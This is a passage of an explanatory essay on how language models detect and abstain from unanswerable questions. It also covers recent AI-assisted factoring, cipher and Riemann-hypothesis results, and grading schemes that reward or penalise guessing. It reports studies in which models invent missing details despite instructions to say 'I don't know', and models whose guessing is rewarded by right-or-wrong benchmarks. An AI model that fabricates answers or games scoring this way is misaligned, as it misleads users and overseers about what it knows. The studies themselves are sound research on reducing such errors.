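When the direction was built and tested on the same dataset, the method identified 84 per cent of unanswerable questions with Llama and 82 per cent with Gemma. An ordinary probe identified slightly more, about 87 and 86 per cent. But on new datasets, the probe's performance dropped by 30 per cent on average, while the direction's dropped by only 7 per cent.

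Adding the direction at high strength made the models abstain on 97 per cent of unanswerable questions, but also on 95 per cent of answerable ones. The direction clearly influences whether a model abstains, which is what the researchers selected it for, but the experiment doesn't show that adding it makes a model better at judging whether a passage contains the answer.

### Recognising the problem but answering anyway

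A model may carry information about whether a question is answerable without always acting on it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The questions came from a dataset of maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. One problem involves a calculation with the symbol ⊗, which is never defined. Although the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, the models did so on only 17 to 54 per cent of the unsolvable problems in the test set. In the other cases they either invented the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens.

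The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model would otherwise have run out of space, it said "I don't know" at least once. Probes on the models' activations became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right over 80 per cent of the time.

When the researchers asked the interrupted models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often identified the flaw. This is limited evidence that they had already detected it, because the request revealed that there was a flaw and may have prompted them to find it. The probes are better evidence, though they were far from perfect.

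When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, Liu and colleagues also inserted an instruction not to make assumptions and to stop if information was missing. Abstention rose from 17 to 61 per cent for the model that had abstained least and from 54 to 78 per cent for the one that had abstained most. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The models could usually abstain when prompted, which suggests that detecting the flaw was only part of their difficulty.

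Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that produce this behaviour. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Before writing its first token, a language model gives every possible token a score. The researchers defined a margin

Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention).

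A model with a positive margin leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6 per cent of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11 to 41 per cent across models.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that lead a model to answer or abstain by attaching an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. Components whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open promote abstention, and those whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promote answering. Together, the two groups typically made up about 5 per cent of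 a model's components.

The components that promote answering tended to be in the model's earlier layers. Those that promote abstention were in later layers and were often too weak to reverse its tendency to answer. Moderately strengthening the later components cut wrong decisions to answer from about 30 to 20 per cent, but raised wrong decisions to abstain from 32 to 42 per cent.

The components that promote answering do more than oppose the other group. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, the models switched from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse (32 per cent against 3). The researchers infer that these components also help the model to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. A small network trained on the activity of both groups decided correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the sign of the margin, and wrongly abstained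 less than half as often.

The phrase "the model knows but answers anyway" slightly overstates these findings, because a probe can show that the information is present without showing that the model has formed a judgement. Researchers train a probe or network with correct labels, so it may combine scattered clues that the model itself never combines.

Asking models for their judgement avoids this problem, and Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, did so with 12 frontier models. The questions included whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a client its best forecast, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Given only the question, the models gave a forecast 6.5 per cent of the time. With a professional-looking panel of market indicators, that rose to 54 per cent,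 and in another test invented figures had about the same effect as real ones. But when Aggarwal first asked the models whether the question was knowable, they called it inherently unpredictable 90 per cent of the time and then gave a forecast in only 0.4 per cent of those cases.

The 54 per cent figure overstates the gap because it includes forecasts close to 50 per cent, and a forecast of roughly even odds can be an honest answer to an unpredictable question. If we count only forecasts at least 15 percentage points away from even odds, the figure falls to 7.5 per cent. The more useful finding is that the models could recognise unpredictable questions when asked to, and that an explicit check before answering changed what they did.

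### Unknowable or merely unfamiliar?

A model may treat a question as unanswerable only because it contains a name or phrase that rarely appeared in the training data. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka examined the activations of Polish models before they began to answer questions. The activations separated well-known people and things from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, but were much less useful for predicting whether the answer would be correct.

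Many tests mix the two properties. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compares 100 factual questions with 100 "unknowable" ones about nonexistent people, fictional diseases, fabricated citations and future events. A model could spot most of the unknowable questions by noticing an unfamiliar name. The question about the potter's meal would be a harder test, because Ur, bread and fish are all familiar.

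In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to compare different kinds of unanswerable question. They trained probes on six models, using two datasets for each of three kinds: maths problems with missing information, questions that a passage doesn't answer, and questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Probes transferred well between datasets of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 for the maths problems and 0.77 to 0.90 for the passage questions. But probes trained on SelfAware, one of the "nobody knows" datasets, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths datasets, about the same as guessing.

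This may be evidence of a separate signal for "nobody can know", or it could be due to wording. In both "nobody knows" datasets, the answerable questions come from ordinary trivia collections, while the datasets' creators wrote the unanswerable ones separately. A simple classifier using only the words in each question separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that wording could predict, the probes still worked on the dataset they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92. But transfer from SelfAware to the maths problems improved noticeably in three of the six models, so the apparent separation partly disappeared. The researchers conclude that the question is unresolved.

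The same problem complicates other results. Lavi and colleagues derived their directions from questions about passages, and found that these worked moderately well on SelfAware after they adjusted the cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues used the other "nobody knows" dataset as one of their three. The questions in the other two lack a necessary passage, and anyone with the right page could answer them. These results don't establish that a model distinguishes facts that are only missing from the prompt from those that nobody knows.

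In each of the additional subject areas that Aggarwal tested, a model could have scored perfectly by declining every question that contained the word "will", because all of the unpredictable questions contained it and none of the answerable ones did. Aggarwal therefore made another set in which answerable questions also used "will", and found that a small model trained to decline unpredictable questions had not learned only this rule.

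*SILICA* (2026) tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions by using tiny invented languages, for which it is possible to prove whether the examples in a prompt determine a unique answer. When models had to reply without visible reasoning, they answered determined and undetermined questions at rates that differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Larger models abstained more often, but almost regardless of whether there was an answer. Visible reasoning improved the results of a model with 235 billion parameters, though not enough to solve the task. It brought no such improvement for a model with 1.7 billion.

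To separate "nobody can know" from "this looks unfamiliar", an experiment would need to vary the two independently, for example by using distant digits.

| | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar number | 10^100th decimal digit of 1/7 | 10^100th decimal digit of pi |
| Unfamiliar number | 10^100th decimal digit of 1/271 | 10^100th decimal digit of √271 |

The decimals of 1/271 repeat the five digits 00369, and 10^100 is divisible by 5, so the answer to the question in the lower left of the table is 9. A signal that tracks familiarity would separate the rows, while one that tracks whether an answer is within reach would separate the columns.

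A probe trained on such questions might learn only that fractions are easy, so researchers should also test it on other kinds of question. They could ask a model that can run code to reverse two hashes that look equally random, one of a four-digit PIN, which it can find by trying every possibility, and one of a random 40-digit number, which it can't. They could also compare the potter's meal with an ancient meal that is described in a surviving text the model has never read about. If the signal is equally strong for both meals, it tracks whether the model lacks the answer rather than whether anyone could know it.

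A probe that passed these tests would still not show that the model uses the signal. To test that, researchers could strengthen the signal while the model works on each of the four questions about digits. If the signal represents a judgement about what is within reach, the model should become more willing to decline the questions about pi and √271 but still answer 8 and 9 for the fractions. If the model starts declining all four, the researchers have probably found only a general tendency to abstain.

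## When does an unanswerable question become answerable?

A language model learns from its training text which questions nobody can answer, and that text stops at some date. If somebody answers one of those questions later, the model may still treat it as unanswerable. In the autumn of 2026, people working with AI answered several such questions in code-breaking, history and mathematics.

### A record that fell twice in 16 days

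In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. The list has since been a public measure of how secure RSA encryption is. In February 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which has 829 binary digits. According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the work would have taken one processor core roughly 2,700 years, and it was spread over tens of thousands of machines.

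That record lasted six and a half years. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) credits Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, with factoring the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) attributes both results to people using AI coding agents to adapt open-source software to run on graphics processors in idle machines. An early Scientific American article, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, said that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but he had released few details by then.

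According to PostQuantum.com, the records came from better use of software and hardware, not from a new factoring method. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should need about three times as much computation as RSA-250, which would be around 8,000 core-years, and called it "certainly feasible". So although nobody had factored RSA-260 until 3 September, it was probably wrong well before then to say that nobody could.

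The keys that protect real messages are still much harder to break. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. Cryptographers usually rate 2048-bit RSA, the common minimum today, at about 112 bits, so factoring a number that size would take about 2^38, or 270 billion, times as much work. But Weis says many organisations with data-centre graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, said in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that researchers need regular factoring records to keep their advice on key sizes up to date. An AI that gives such advice from memory also needs to know the latest records.

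An outdated belief about factoring is easy to correct. If a user supplies Lu's 130-digit factor, a model that can run code can confirm with one division that somebody has factored RSA-260.

### Ciphers that needed patience and ciphers that needed evidence

In 1809 Napoleon ordered a coded letter to one of his generals, and two dozen lines of it remained undeciphered in an online archive until 2026. Carter Church, an AI engineer, solved the cipher in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and needed to learn very little about code-breaking. He then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). By mid-October people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list, nearly all of them within a month.

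Many of these had stayed unsolved for lack of attention. The traditional methods work but take weeks, and Church points out that historians have more important problems to solve. That a letter had gone unread for two centuries was therefore weak evidence that it was hard to read.

Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. Claude Shannon's work from the 1940s gives a rough estimate of how much ciphertext is enough to identify the key:

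letters needed ≈ (bits in the key) / (redundant bits per letter of the language).

A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information and a letter of ordinary English about 1.5, so each letter of ciphertext provides about 3.2 bits for ruling out wrong keys. About 28 letters are enough to identify the key. With far fewer, several readings fit equally well, and a more capable AI would only find more of them. Old diplomatic ciphers often had hundreds of symbols, so they need much longer texts.

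A paragraph that the French ambassador Charles de Danzay wrote in cipher in 1574 may have been too short in this way. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), a post on Tomokiyo's blog, describes how Sergey Ryabov solved it by finding the missing evidence, a 1578 letter from Danzay with the decipherment written in the margin.

A shortage of data also makes false solutions more likely. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. Vals AI, which ran the attempt, had told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. But readers of the post linked to a claimed refutation, and one quoted a claim that the two-line cipher doesn't appear in the original 1653 book. Until specialists settle this, an AI should say only that someone has proposed a solution.

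### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The inputs at which it equals zero are called its zeros, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line. For over 160 years, "nobody knows whether this is true" was the correct answer.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) described an attempt by an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

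Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October AI had proved a weaker statement, that the zeros keep at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's post, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

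The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check that found no errors and offers a draft guide for human readers, already 265 pages long.

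A model trained on text up to August 2026 would still call the problem open, and could support this with good sources. If a user mentions the proof, the model has some reason for doubt, because people have announced many false proofs since 1859. That would justify asking for a source or searching for one, but not telling the user they are wrong. If the model can't search, it could say "It was open in August 2026, when my training data ended, and I can't check whether that has changed."

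### What more computing can't change

Nobody had proved that these ciphers were unbreakable or that the Riemann hypothesis was unprovable. Faster machines make no difference when something has been proved impossible. Nobody can recover a one-time pad message from the ciphertext once every copy of the key has burned, and no procedure can solve every instance of an undecidable problem.

Even a proof like this applies only if its assumptions hold. Shannon's theorem assumes that each key is used only once, but in the 1940s Soviet suppliers issued some one-time pad pages twice. If two messages use the same key, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, which a codebreaker can work on. American codebreakers in the Venona project used such duplicates to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

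Computing can't recover lost evidence either, but it is much harder to be sure that evidence is lost. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum to charcoal, and unrolling one risked destroying it. Researchers now X-ray the scrolls and use AI to find the writing inside. In June 2026, researchers in Italy announced that they had virtually unrolled an entire scroll for the first time and found a work on ethics, according to The Straits Times. The writing had survived, but people had no way to read it. No comparable evidence of the potter's meal is known to survive, though no theorem rules out finding some.

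### Four grades of "cannot"

"I can't answer that" could mean any of four things, and each needs different support.

| Grade | What supports it | What could change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved impossible | A proof whose assumptions hold in this case | Finding that an assumption is false | "If the key was random, used once and destroyed, nobody can recover this message from the ciphertext." |
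| No known method | A search of what experts have published | A new idea or a new find | "As of December 2026, I know of no record of what this potter ate." |
| Too costly today | An estimate of the work, using the best known method | Cheaper hardware, better software or a faster method | "As of December 2026, factoring a well-made 2048-bit key would cost far more than anyone could spend." |
| I have not tried | Only the system's own work so far | An attempt | "I haven't tried to solve this cipher yet in this conversation." |

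The last three should include a date. "The largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored by the end of 2025 had 829 bits" is still true, but the same sentence without a date became false in September 2026. The date should be that of the information, not the conversation. A model with no search tool and training data ending in 2025 shouldn't write "as of December 2026" just because it has access to today's date.

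An AI that cites a proof of impossibility doesn't need to date its answer, but it should state the proof's assumptions so the user can check them. It should also say whether the proof applies to the user's specific question or, as with undecidability, only to the problem in general.

The most common error is probably to claim that a question is harder to answer than the evidence shows. A model that fails to solve a cipher can't honestly say that no method is known unless it has looked up what other people have tried, or that solving it would take too much work unless it has estimated the work. It also can't say that finding out what the potter ate has been proved impossible, however unlikely it may be that evidence will turn up.

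### How much effort to make before abstaining

"I have not tried" is an honest answer, but often an unhelpful one. Whether the AI should try depends on what an answer is worth to the user and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Another hour of work is worthwhile if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that the hour produces the answer, V is the value of the answer, and c is the cost of the hour, including the user's wait.

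Suppose a historian would pay £250 to have a letter deciphered, and each hour of computing costs £20. An hour is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 8 per cent. Suppose also that the AI's methods have an even chance of being able to solve the cipher and, if they can, a 30 per cent chance of solving it in each hour. The first hour then has a 15 per cent chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the methods can work, so the chance falls to 12.4 per cent for the second hour, 9.9 per cent for the third and 7.7 per cent for the fourth. The fourth hour is below the 8 per cent threshold, so the AI should stop after three failed hours.

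For a random 128-bit key, a billion guesses would have about three chances in 10^30 of success, and the AI needn't make any.

The estimates of success are the weak part of this calculation. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many conjectures it could resolve, while Claude seems to have underestimated what it could do on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical at first, possibly because it had learned in training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. Beliefs about the limits of AI go out of date with each new model.

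Claude's first 650 ideas failed. The staff member running the attempt, who isn't a mathematician, told it to try again and sent messages such as "keep going". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Thirty of the copies tried and failed to develop new ideas, and two developed the main ones. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens in total.

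Those 650 failures were weak evidence about the second attempt's chances, because that attempt went much deeper. They would have been overwhelming evidence for stopping if they had been independent and thorough tests. A model's decision to continue should therefore depend on whether it has a different approach left, as well as on how often it has failed. Partial results should also count as part of V, since this attempt missed its goal but still improved a long-standing bound. However, one success doesn't show that persistence usually succeeds, and companies have less reason to publicise long runs that produce nothing.

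Some features of a question make it more likely to be answered. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, suggests looking for problems that experts have already identified and whose data are fully digitised. Breen puts most weight on whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

That last condition affects the cost of trying as well as the chance of success. A wrong factor of an RSA number fails a single division, so a failed search wastes only time and money. On a very short cipher, a longer search also has more opportunities to find a wrong reading that looks right. If f is the chance of presenting such an answer and H is the harm it would do, the condition becomes

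p × V − f × H > c.

If a false reading would harm the historian as much as a true one would help, an hour of computing with an 8 per cent chance of giving the right answer and a 12 per cent chance of giving a convincing wrong one isn't worth running, even if it's free.

Usually the user knows V better than the AI does. Someone who asks about an old cipher in passing may want a two-sentence reply, while an archivist might gladly wait all night. For anything longer than a quick attempt, the AI can estimate for the user how much work it would take and how likely it is to succeed, then ask whether to go ahead. If it then fails, it should report what it tried and for how long, so that the next person or model doesn't have to start by trying the same 650 ideas.

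## Why do models guess, and what would make them stop?

Language models sometimes guess even when told not to. In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such guesses to two causes. Models first learn by imitating text, which produces errors even if the text contains none, and developers then judge them by tests that reward guessing.

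### Errors from imitation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large amount of text. This produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors. Their proof relates generating valid responses to judging whether a response is valid. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can use it as a judge by counting a response as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model is a bad judge, it must also generate errors.

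The theorem uses these symbols:

- c is a prompt and r is a response to it.
- V_c is the set of valid responses to c, which includes "I don't know", and E_c is the set of plausible but wrong ones.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors, and p̂ is the base model's distribution.
- err is the probability that the base model's response is wrong.
- k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and K is the smallest number of wrong ones.

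The judging test is half real and half fake. Half of its examples are prompts with responses from the training text, and the other half are prompts with wrong responses picked at random. The model counts as accepting a response if p̂(r | c) is above 1/K. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of examples it gets wrong. Theorem 1 is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − k/K − δ.

The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of prompts and responses that the model accepts. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses fall in that set and how often the training text does.

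The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a wrong response, the model gives that response a probability above 1/K. The same response appears in the test with a probability of at most 1/(2K), so the model generates such errors at least twice as often as the judge wrongly accepts them in the test.

The judge can also reject valid responses. Suppose it rejects 30 per cent of the responses in the training text. This adds only 15 percentage points to err_iiv, because only half of the test comes from the training text. If δ is zero, the model's own responses also fall below the threshold 30 per cent of the time. For each prompt, at most k of the responses below the threshold are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/K. The model therefore produces errors at least 30 per cent of the time, minus k/K, which is again about twice the contribution to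 err_iiv.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it optimizes the model's predictions. If the model generated the accepted responses too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve those predictions.

Suppose a model is asked for a birthday it has never seen, and its training text always answers such questions with a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With no information about which date is right, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, which is right for the fake half of the test and wrong for the real half, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model errs at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent, of the time. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

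Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are from the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The method comes from Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the birds in a survey belong to species that appear only once in it, there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model has probably never seen about 20 per cent of the birthdays that people will ask about.

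Theorem 2 covers facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18 per cent. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the bound is useless. With many examples, the bound is nearly as strong as possible, because Kalai and colleagues construct a model with δ = 0 that errs only about 20 per cent of the time.

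The singleton rate doesn't explain every error. A paper's title usually appears in many places, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing such facts.

The theorem also applies only to questions that the training text answers. An honest writer would say that nobody knows what a particular potter ate in 2000 BC, and a base model that imitated that writer would give the same answer. Imitation therefore probably makes a model more likely to guess an obscure person's birthday than the answer to a famous mystery.

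### Ciphertext without the key

In an appendix, Kalai and colleagues apply Theorem 1 to encryption. The training text consists of prompts of the form "What is the decryption of h?", each followed by the correct message. The messages are random, and all are encrypted with the same secret key. "I don't know" would be a valid response, but it never appears in the training text.

Judging a response now means telling whether a message really matches a ciphertext. Kalai and colleagues say that a judge β-breaks the cipher if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2. With β = 1 it is never wrong, and with β = 0 it needs to do no better than a coin toss. If the model doesn't β-break the cipher, then 2 × err_iiv is more than 1 − β. There are two valid responses to each prompt and |M| − 1 wrong ones, where |M| is the number of possible messages. Theorem 1 then gives their Observation 2, that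 the model produces a wrong decryption with probability at least

1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ.

Suppose the messages are four-digit PINs and the model fails to break the cipher at β = 0.01, meaning it can't tell right from wrong decryptions even 50.5 per cent of the time. If δ is zero, at least 98.98 per cent of its responses are wrong. For random 128-bit messages, this minimum is 99 per cent to more than 35 decimal places. If the only possible messages are YES and NAY, |M| is 2 and the bound falls below zero, so it doesn't guarantee any errors, although a blind guess would be wrong half the time.

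When the base model is given a ciphertext it can't decrypt, it gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" because it imitates people who had the key. In the training text, a confident message follows every ciphertext, so the model writes a confident message too.

None of this makes errors inevitable after further training. A model that always answers "I don't know" never gives a wrong decryption, which is consistent with the theorem. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, so everything it generates is in the set of accepted responses, while nothing in the training text is. δ is therefore 1, and the bound drops below zero. A model that can't break the cipher must make errors if it closely imitates the training text, but developers can train it to stop imitating that text so closely. Kalai and colleagues mention an even simpler system that doesn't hallucinate, a database of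 questions and answers with a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else.

They call a model calibrated if its δ is small, which is different from its stated confidence matching its accuracy. A model that answers "I can't decrypt this, and any particular PIN has one chance in 10,000" has a δ of 1, but its stated confidence is exactly right. The *Nature* version accepts that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in the δ sense.

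### Right-or-wrong grading

After pretraining, developers use feedback and rewards to turn a base model into an assistant, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Their Observation 1 is that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. "I don't know" always scores zero, while at least one answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero. The expected score is 0.1 points for a random guess at the 10^100th digit of pi and about 3 × 10^−39 points for a guess at a hidden 128-bit string.

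The researchers checked ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks replies out of ten, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

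The effect shows up in scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would have picked o4-mini.

Better search tools would reduce guessing but wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still gains by guessing when its search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some real-world questions can't be answered.

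Observation 1 is hard to dispute, but it concerns what tests reward. How much the tests shape models is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to guide their choices of data, architecture and algorithms. This is plausible, though developers also have commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing errors.

### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs λ points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

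q − λ(1 − q).

This is above zero exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ). To make the break-even point equal to a chosen confidence target t, set t = λ/(1 + λ) and solve for λ:

λ = t/(1 − t).

A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The first version of the paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a target of two-thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.

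Here is how the rule works for a random 128-bit string and for a friend's encrypted yes-or-no reply, with and without earlier emails that make YES 70 per cent likely. The figures are expected scores for answering. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Target | Penalty | 128-bit string | Yes or no, no other evidence | Yes or no, with emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Just above 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 |
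| 0.75 | 3 | −3 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −9 | −4 | −2 |

For the 128-bit string, any realistic penalty makes guessing a mistake. For the yes-or-no question, a model that tosses a coin does as well on average at a target of 0.5 as one that abstains, so a tester who wants to discourage blind guesses needs a higher target. In the email example, a model should say YES at a target of 0.5 and abstain at 0.75, even though its evidence is the same. A model that says "I don't know" can therefore have some idea of the answer but not be sure enough to risk the penalty.

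In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rule changes which models look better. They ran four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 42 per cent for GPT-5. When they instead stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard, even though it made the models more reliable.

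Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to stated penalties

Users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a model might learn to hold back only when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, and that such tests could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. But people would first have to agree on how harmful each error is. A made-up acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, but few cases are that clear. A company that deploys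 a model could put a confidence target in its standing instructions so that users wouldn't have to, though someone would still need to check that the model follows it in ordinary conversation.

Any particular target is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers reply that a stated target is still fair because every model is given the rule. Several human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used announced penalties for wrong answers.

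A more serious problem is that honest answers often don't fit into "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know". If a model says that YES is 70 per cent likely, a marker has to count this as either an answer or an abstention, and both lose information. "Some time in autumn" is a useful reply to a question about Kalai's birthday, but it isn't a date. Kalai and colleagues agree that their three categories are crude, but defend them as an improvement on two.

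Another option is to grade the probabilities that models state, but this grade has to be combined with one for correctness. Some benchmarks already report calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrong, state 0 per cent confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

### Rewarding honest confidence

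Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. Ordinary training gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their method the model also states a confidence q, and the reward is

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is s, the expected reward is highest when q = s, and it then equals s². Since s² grows with s, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting the real odds. For the 10^100th digit of pi, a guess with 10 per cent confidence has an expected reward of 0.01. The same guess with 90 per cent confidence has an expected reward of −0.63.

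Logarithmic loss also rewards honest forecasts, but if it replaced the squared penalty, guessing the digit with 10 per cent confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.23. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "12", with 0 per cent confidence, which would earn zero.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0. On six other datasets, accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training (56.2 against 53.9 per cent), but calibration error was still 0.21. The model's confidences in incompatible answers also sometimes added up to more than 100 per cent.

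The loss of accuracy can be larger. In one variant, Damani and colleagues had a model imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before training it on mathematics. The model became the best calibrated of their mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model with ordinary training.

### Training a model to follow a target

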